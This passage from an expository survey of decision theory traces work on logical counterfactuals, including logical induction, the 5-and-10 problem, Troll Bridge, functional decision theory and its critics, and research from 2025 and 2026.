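A different approach is to give the agent probabilities for sentences it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (2016), from MIRI, describes an algorithm that does this for every sentence in a language such as PA's. It treats each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price is the sentence's probability. A slow theorem prover adds facts each day, and traders, which are programs that run in polynomial time, buy and sell at the current prices. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, show that this condition has many consequences, among them that prices can reflect whether a sentence is true before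 the theorem prover settles it.

An agent can use these prices to estimate its payoff conditional on each action. But over time the market predicts the agent's action more accurately, and the probability of the other actions falls towards zero. The estimates for those actions then have almost no basis.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant shows how this brings back the 5-and-10 problem. The agent faces the two notes every day and takes the one with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses it to push the estimate for the $10 below the estimate for the $5. It uses conditional bets, which the market refunds if the condition is false. The agent takes the $5, so the trader's accurate bets about the $5 break even and the market refunds its bets about the $10. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the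 next day. Garrabrant called this obstacle "untaken actions are not observable".

The wealthy trader is a worst case, and a reply to the post points out that one can fix this example. If the market assigns probability 1 to every proved sentence and respects simple logical relations, the agent will take the $10, because the payoffs follow directly from the code. The problem remains when the agent has to learn payoffs it cannot prove.

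The usual remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent ignores its estimates with some small probability ε and picks an action at random. The trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10 while exploring, and the agent eventually takes the $10 on all but a small fraction of days. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that uncertainty alone is not enough, because a nonzero probability makes a conditional estimate well defined but does not make it reasonable. Repeated experience of similar games does help.

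Exploration is obviously dangerous when one of the actions is disastrous. It also fails when someone is predicting the agent. Garrabrant considers a predictor that has the same information as the agent and so cannot tell when the agent will explore. To put numbers on his example, suppose the agent keeps the note it takes, either $5 or $10, and also gets $100 times the probability that the predictor assigns to its taking the $5. An agent that nearly always takes the $5 gets about $105 a day. On the rare days when it explores by taking the $10, the prediction is the same, so it gets about $110. It concludes that the $10 is better and switches. Once the predictor learns about the switch, the agent gets only about $10 a day. The agent's mistake is to sample what happens when it takes the $10 at random and use the result to decide what to take deliberately. Similarly, an exploring agent learns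 to defect against an opponent that tries to imitate it, because its random defections do not affect the imitation.

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor foresees all exploration. Suppose the agent knows a bit, 0 or 1, that the predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 on a 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1. But an agent that sees a 0 gains nothing from the prediction, and one that sees a 1 can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0, so the agent takes the $10 either way and misses the reward. Garrabrant compares this with poker, where a player with nothing to hide still gains by acting as if they might have something to hide.

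When the bit is an ordinary observation, UDT handles this by choosing a policy. If the bit is the result of a calculation, the agent may have no earlier probabilities to go back to, because a logical inductor's beliefs do not come from updating a fixed prior. An agent that has not yet learned the bit would also want to commit to the better policy, so it would change its own decision theory if it could.

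### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, later wrote up a story version of Eisenstat's counterexample under the name *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the version for proof-searching agents, the dumb reason is that PA is inconsistent.

| | PA consistent | PA inconsistent |
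|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The agent searches for proofs about its payoffs and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Suppose PA proves that crossing implies −10 and the agent crosses anyway. Its code makes it cross only if PA has also proved a better payoff for crossing. PA then proves two different payoffs for an action that it also proves the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if PA proves that crossing implies −10, crossing does imply −10. PA can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing implies −10, and the agent stays.

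Staying off the bridge is reasonable enough for this agent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent could never have proved that the bridge was safe. But the agent is also certain that the bridge would explode, which is strange because stepping onto a bridge cannot make arithmetic inconsistent.

An agent that weighs probabilities also refuses to cross. Suppose it assigns probability zero to anything that PA refutes and follows a version of the chicken rule, crossing if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise it chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the two are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose again that PA proves that crossing implies −10, and that the agent crosses. Its expected payoff for crossing was then at most −10, which is worse than staying, so only the chicken rule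 can have made it cross, and the bridge explodes. Löb's theorem completes the argument as before. The result does not depend on how likely the agent thinks an explosion is. The agent would stay even if an explosion meant losing only a millionth of a point and a safe crossing gained it 10 points.

The chicken rule still keeps PA from proving that the agent will not cross. But it also introduces a bad explanation for crossing, and the argument against crossing relies on that explanation. Fallenstein had noticed the underlying weakness in a variant of the 5-and-10 problem. The rule guarantees that each action occurs in some situation that PA cannot rule out, but in that situation PA may "prove" that the agent will do something else. The agent will be misled if the universe works differently in such situations than in the real one.

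Replacing the rule with exploration does not help if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent explores. Demski says an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time it crosses on purpose, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. He does not give the proof for that case.

Some readers thought the agent was right to stay, because it would cross only if it had proved that crossing is safe, and only an inconsistent system could prove that. Demski answered with a chess example. A player sees that putting the queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves, but then reasons that only bad players endanger their queens, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. The move looks bad only because the player has assumed that whoever makes it is bad. Another commenter said that someone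 who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use the same inference to decide whether to cross. Using it to decide is the mistake EDT makes when it treats an act as evidence about the actor.

### Demski's proposal

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, from April 2021, Demski describes the problem as "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics. He first argues for EDT. An agent has a counterfactual expectation for each act, which is what it thinks it would get by choosing that act, and also the conditional expectation that EDT uses. Demski argues that if the two differ, a bookmaker can *Dutch-book* the agent, which means offering it bets that it will accept and that together guarantee a loss. Roughly, the agent prices a bet differently when it treats its act as news than when it is choosing, and the bookmaker can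 exploit the difference. The two expectations should therefore be equal. But an agent that calculates the counterfactual expectation from the conditional one, as EDT does, refuses to cross the bridge.

Demski proposes keeping the counterfactual and conditional expectations equal in practice without calculating one from the other. The agent chooses by its counterfactual expectations, which start at 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Suppose, as before, that PA proves that crossing implies −10. The conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10. If the agent crosses, it may therefore have crossed because crossing looked best, in which case the bridge stands. A proof that crossing implies −10 would then no longer guarantee that it does, so Löb's theorem does not apply and the argument produces no such proof. Without that proof, the conditional expectation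 can also stay at 10, and the two expectations differ only under the false supposition that the proof exists.

A troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who does not follow EDT. Since agents that follow EDT do not cross, nobody could cross safely, and refusing would no longer be a mistake. In an exchange about Troll Bridge, one reader objected that Demski's agent must be prepared to act against a proof. Demski accepted that any solution requires this, because an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will accept the Löbian argument.

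The harder task is to explain how the two expectations come to match. Demski considers a simple rule: once the agent has acted, its counterfactual expectation for that act must equal what it got. Newcomb's problem shows that this is not enough. Suppose the small box holds $1, and the big one holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. One trader in the market follows causal reasoning and always values taking both boxes at $1 more than taking one. Another values taking one box at $10 and taking both at $1. If the agent takes one box and gets $10, the result is consistent with both traders' views. A market that mostly follows the first trader will then estimate that taking both boxes would have paid $11. Because the agent didn't take both, that estimate will never be tested, and the second trader will probably never recover its money.

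Conditional bets would avoid this, because the market would refund the bets about taking both boxes. But under the usual formula for conditional probability, once someone proves that crossing implies an explosion, the probability of crossing safely is zero, and the agent again refuses to cross. Demski wanted a bet that the market refunds when the agent does not take the act, but whose price does not have to follow such a proof. He had not constructed one, or found extra rules for counterfactuals that would have the same effect. He also had not proved that such an agent would learn the right expectations, or that it would keep its design if it could rewrite itself. The proposal does not address Garrabrant's hidden bit. "Mostly settled" therefore overstates his progress. Demski had identified the step in the Löbian argument that an agent could reject, but he had not found an agent that rejects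 it and still learns.

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a learning theory called infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only partly, asked in the comments for a specific case in which such an agent would fail by not respecting logic. Demski had none. He thought such agents might well handle Troll Bridge by discarding the hypotheses that fail on it, but that this would not show what the correct reasoning is. He later worked on self-modification. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results, for several versions of UDT, on when agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time. *Counterfactual Induction* returns to proof length. It modifies logical induction by replacing probabilities with a more general kind of valuation, so that the lengths of proofs give definite answers about impossible worlds.

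## Reinterpreting the impossible choice, or doing without it, 2017 to 2026

Four years before Demski's proposal, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) based a decision theory on logical counterfactuals but left open how to calculate them. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. An FDT agent considers each output the function might return, imagines that everything depending on that output changes to match, and chooses the output with the best result.

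Yudkowsky and Soares use a notion of dependence that is broader than causation. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and neither causes the other's answer, but both answers *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, so imagining one of them green doesn't change the color of the other.

This distinction is supposed to separate FDT from EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision function and would be there whatever the function returned. In Newcomb's problem, the same agent takes one box, because the predictor's model of the agent does compute that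 function.

### An operator nobody can define

To state the theory in full, Yudkowsky and Soares would need an operator, called *true*, that takes a logical sentence and changes the agent's probabilities to those appropriate to a scenario in which the sentence holds. They say it is not clear how to define one, and instead assume that the agent comes with a graph like the one in the 2014 paper. Pearl had explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody had explained how to infer arrows that start at a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT".

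They consider the gap "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false" without knowing whether they are contradictory. People also notice when someone is predicting them and think sensibly about what follows. An FDT agent needs to evaluate only a narrow range of counterpossibles, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's function returned something else.

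The example from mathematics is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician who does not know whether a conjecture is true can treat both answers as possible, which is logical uncertainty. The hard case is an agent that can work out what its function returns and still has to evaluate the alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reply to anyone who thinks the whole idea absurd, which is that CDT's suppositions are also impossible in a deterministic world.

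### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory* in December 2018, and several of them concern the impossible supposition.

When mathematicians argue by contradiction, they suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work in the same way, any statement follows from them. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

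Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent under the supposition. The agent must presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic to calculate anything, but arithmetic entails what the function really returns. The agent would therefore be certain of both the axioms and something they refute, which the ordinary laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that James Joyce's theorem supporting CDT carries over to FDT, but that theorem assumes probabilities that obey those laws.

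Another worry is that supposing FDT returned a different answer in one problem might also change its answers in other problems. An agent might then choose an act because of benefits that come from a different act in a different situation. Schwarz gives an example in which the supposition changes the past. Someone is deciding whether to have children, knows that doing so would make their own life miserable, and has reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, this person would probably not exist. They would rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT recommends having children, while CDT recommends against it, which would avoid the misery.

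### Whichever algorithm the agent runs

Schwarz asked why the supposition had to be impossible. An agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is possible, since such agents exist. Kocurek develops this suggestion for FDT in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, although he himself favours CDT.

His argument depends on an ambiguity in "the agent's algorithm". The phrase "the winning lottery number" has the same ambiguity. If the winning number is 4,127, the winning number could have been even, because a different number could have won, but 4,127 itself could not have been even. Philosophers call the reading *de dicto* when the phrase means whichever number wins, and *de re* when it means the particular number that won.

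The supposition "if my algorithm had returned 'one box'" is impossible when read de re, as being about one particular function. The de dicto reading is about situations in which the agent runs some algorithm that returns "one box". Those situations are possible, so ordinary theories of counterfactuals apply. Kocurek says this reading is arguably enough to give FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. It also suits most people, who don't know which function describes their decisions.

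The difficulty returns for an agent that is certain which function it runs and stays certain even while supposing a different output. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. Under it, "whichever algorithm I run" and "this very function" must refer to the same function, even within the supposition. The condition could hold for a decision theorist with unshakeable convictions, or for an AI that can read its own source code, which is the kind of agent MIRI began with.

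Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar escape in which the agent asks how it would do with a different decision function. They objected that the predictor predicts the agent's actual function, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the other one. This objection is much weaker when the predictor examines the agent, because a predictor facing a different agent would have examined a different function. It remains strong in Soares and Fallenstein's example of a researcher with a stolen copy of the agent's code. If the agent ran different code today, the stolen copy's output would be the same. To get FDT's answer, one must imagine that the code was already different before the theft. The possible reading therefore needs a rule about how far back to change the world.

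### What philosophers offer for the impossible reading

For agents that cannot use the de dicto reading, Kocurek points to three families of theory. On *similarity* accounts, whether a counterfactual is true depends on the nearest worlds in which its "if" part holds, and these can be impossible worlds. *Grounding* accounts add nodes to causal diagrams for facts that could not have been otherwise. FDT's graph is already close to this. *Counterconventional* accounts, which Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak developed, use no impossible worlds and treat a counterpossible as a shift in the meaning of words. Someone who says "if whales were fish, there would be more species of fish" can be understood as trying out a different use of "fish".

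Work on impossible worlds continues. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) starts by noting that "if Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, while "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. Stalnaker's account makes both true.

Their logic divides worlds into normal and anti-logical ones. In normal worlds, classical logic holds even if deep facts about the nature of things do not, so one can reason that gold with atomic number 50 would still be a metal. In anti-logical worlds, each sentence has its truth value assigned separately, so "A and not A" can be true. A selection function picks the worlds relevant to each "if" part, and a counterfactual is true when its "then" part holds in all of them. In the stronger of their two systems, the function must always pick at least one world,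 so a counterpossible can't be true merely because there are no worlds to check. Huang and Wen prove that both systems are sound, complete and decidable, so a program can determine which formulas are valid.

An output that the program doesn't actually produce fits poorly in either region. In an anti-logical world, "the program takes the $10" and "if it takes the $10, the payoff is $10" can both be true while "the payoff is $10" is false. That inference works in a normal world, but a world that keeps both arithmetic and the program's code also keeps the program's real output. To get a different output, either arithmetic or the code has to change somewhere, and the selection function that would settle where is an input to the logic.

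Kocurek answers Schwarz's worry about probability by appealing to shifts of meaning. A theorist who writes that the probability of "not A" is 1 minus the probability of A is using "not" in its classical sense. But when the theorist describes what an agent imagines, "not" may be the agent's own word, with a shifted meaning. An agent can then be certain of "A and not A" in its own shifted language, while the probabilities still obey the standard laws when the theorist states them in classical language.

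That makes the supposition coherent, but it does not settle which of the agent's usual inferences still work after the shift. In the choice between the two notes, the agent must keep "the $10 note pays $10" and give up some step in the calculation of its own output. Kocurek accepts that the range of possible reinterpretations is vast and that context determines which are reasonable. He concludes that the problem is solvable but that the best solution remains open. He suggests, among other things, that artificial agents could learn which similarity orderings or graphs work best in typical cases. Such an agent would face the obstacle Garrabrant described, because it gets no feedback about acts it never takes.

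### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2020 that the notion of a logical counterfactual is based on a mistake, and offered two ways to do without it.

*Counterfactual nonrealism* is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before the agent chooses between the $5 note and the $10 note, it does not know which it will take. It can reason from the rules of the problem that if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $10, so it takes the $10. Both "if" statements are ordinary logical ones, useful only while the agent is uncertain. Afterwards it knows that it took the $10, so every statement beginning "if I took the $5" is trivially true, and there is nothing more to know about taking the $5.

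The proof-searching agents of 2010 to 2014 already worked this way, so nonrealism has the same problem with spurious counterfactuals. Taylor thought nonrealism would probably need the chicken rule and conceded that Troll Bridge is then a problem. Demski notes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent using some separate notion of counterfactuals has an easy way to cross the bridge, but a nonrealist cannot use this approach.

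Taylor came to prefer *policy-dependent source code*, the view that an agent with a different policy would have had different code. Suppose a robot reads its own code, finds that it is program A, and takes the $10. Later it wonders what would have happened if it had taken the $5. Program A returns "ten", so a world in which A returns "five" is incoherent. On Taylor's view, if the robot had been disposed to take the $5, it would have been running some program B and would have read B instead of A. In Kocurek's terms, the robot knows its code but does not hold that knowledge fixed when it supposes that it took the $5.

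One reader asked why this was better than keeping the code the same and imagining that it ran differently. Taylor replied that worlds with different code are logically coherent, so the agent can reason about them to any depth without reaching a contradiction.

A harder objection arises if the robot has faced the two notes a hundred times and learned that the $10 is always better. A program that would still take the $5 after that history is strange, and the likeliest world containing it may be strange too, perhaps one where a note marked $5 usually pays $100. The robot might then take the $5 because of what happens in a world quite unlike its own. Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals have the same difficulty, since it is just as strange for a program known to maximize money to pick the smaller note. That is a fair point against logical counterfactuals, but it still leaves the robot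 without a way to choose program B.

Taylor also modelled the choice in *linear logic*, in which using a premise consumes it, as a vending machine consumes a coin. The model has a resource called Start and two rules:

- from Start, get End and $5;
- from Start, get End and $10.

Applying either rule uses up Start, so the agent can apply only one. It looks for the proof that leads from Start to End with the most money, and that proof is also its plan of action. Both rules remain valid whichever one it applies. "I could have taken the $5" means that the other rule was available, which doesn't require the agent to have applied both. The model is appealing for the two notes because the options are given at the start. If the model also includes the agent's code, and the agent can calculate that the code returns "ten", then applying the $5 rule gives the code two different outputs, which brings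 back the contradiction.

### Leong on two kinds of "if"

Chris Leong, who has written about counterfactuals on LessWrong, traces spurious proofs to a confusion between the "if" of formal logic and the counterfactual "if". If an agent proves logical conditionals and acts on them as though they were counterfactuals, we should expect it to go wrong, however carefully it orders its proof search. Slepnev's self-fulfilling proof fits this diagnosis well, because every step is valid and the only error is in how the agent uses the conclusion.

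The diagnosis does not supply a replacement. The early agents used the logical "if" because it is the one that proofs can establish. Leong has since argued that counterfactuals can only be explained in terms of other counterfactuals. He sees them as a heuristic that evolution gave us, with no "true" version to be found in the world. One reader doubted that any notion of counterfactuals is fundamentally better than the one people already use. Leong replied that taking one box in Newcomb's problem already seems a fundamental departure from how people trained in traditional decision theory think. A comment in the same discussion, *I think there is “machinery that underlies counterfactual reasoning”*, objects that the question of which counterfactuals suit a decision belongs to decision theory, not to a general theory of counterfactuals.

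### Research in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on decision theory tends to replace the impossible supposition that a deterministic algorithm chose differently with a possible one. None of the four papers below defines what would follow if a program certain of its own code returned a different output.

The statistician Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the decision theory an agent follows as a variable that someone could change, for instance through education. We can then compare theories by the results of teaching each one to a whole population. In Newcomb's problem, let Δ be the amount by which teaching CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects people to take both boxes. People taught CDT gain the $1,000 but lose Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. This is a useful way to compare theories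 from the outside, but an agent that already follows one of them still has to evaluate its own options.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by asking how the predictor works. If it relies on statistical patterns in people's histories, he recommends taking both boxes. He argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, so a chooser could not tell whether they were the real participant or the simulated one. Since they might be the simulation, their choice might cause the million dollars to go into the box, and CDT recommends taking one box without supposing anything impossible.

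Neal does not extend this to the Prisoner's Dilemma between similar people. If players come from groups with different rates of cooperation and each plays someone from their own group, cooperators may well end up richer on average than defectors. He still recommends defecting, because players don't choose their group. The 2014 dispute over copies therefore remains in his version of CDT.

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism has also been implemented in software. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept learning agent of this kind. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it rates each policy by the worst result that any hypothesis allows. Rapoport, Demski's co-author on *Understanding Trust*, supervised the project.

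Its way of learning from observations resembles UDT. When an observation rules out a branch of events, an ordinary agent drops that branch, but this one keeps the branch's contribution to the expected total as a constant. If a branch with probability ½ would have paid 10, then 5 stays in the total. This helps keep the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. In Newcomb's problem, the agent finds the best policy when told the payoffs. It does not have to examine anyone's code to discover how rewards depend on the policy, because the description of the environment already includes this.

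*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is the most ambitious of the four. It comes from a largely Google-based team that includes Marcus Hutter, who created AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues call logical counterfactuals "not yet mathematically well-defined" and use the agent's uncertainty about itself instead. Their agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own policy. When it considers an act, it shifts its belief towards universes in which it performs that act.

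In the game between copies, ignoring small chances of error, an agent might think it equally likely that it and its twin both cooperate or that both defect. When it considers cooperating, only the universe in which both cooperate remains, worth 2, and when it considers defecting, only the one in which both defect remains, worth 1, so it cooperates. If it had treated its own policy and its twin's as independent, it would have defected, as a CDT agent does. Meulemans and colleagues measure this dependence by comparing the joint probability of a policy and an environment with the product of their separate probabilities. Here the joint probability is ½ and the product is ¼, so the base-2 logarithm of their ratio gives one bit of what they call functional similarity.

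They prove that an agent's predictions, including those about itself and other agents of the same kind, converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe. That condition is hard to meet because the universe contains the agent. Their construction, which no computer could run, uses an imaginary oracle that all the agents must share.

The agent follows a form of EDT, so it has some of EDT's old problems. An agent that conditions on its act would pay in Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case, since paying is evidence against the scandal. It can also believe that departing from its usual policy is strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then never departs, so it never learns that the belief was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, including the policy of always taking the $5, some set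 of beliefs makes that policy look best.
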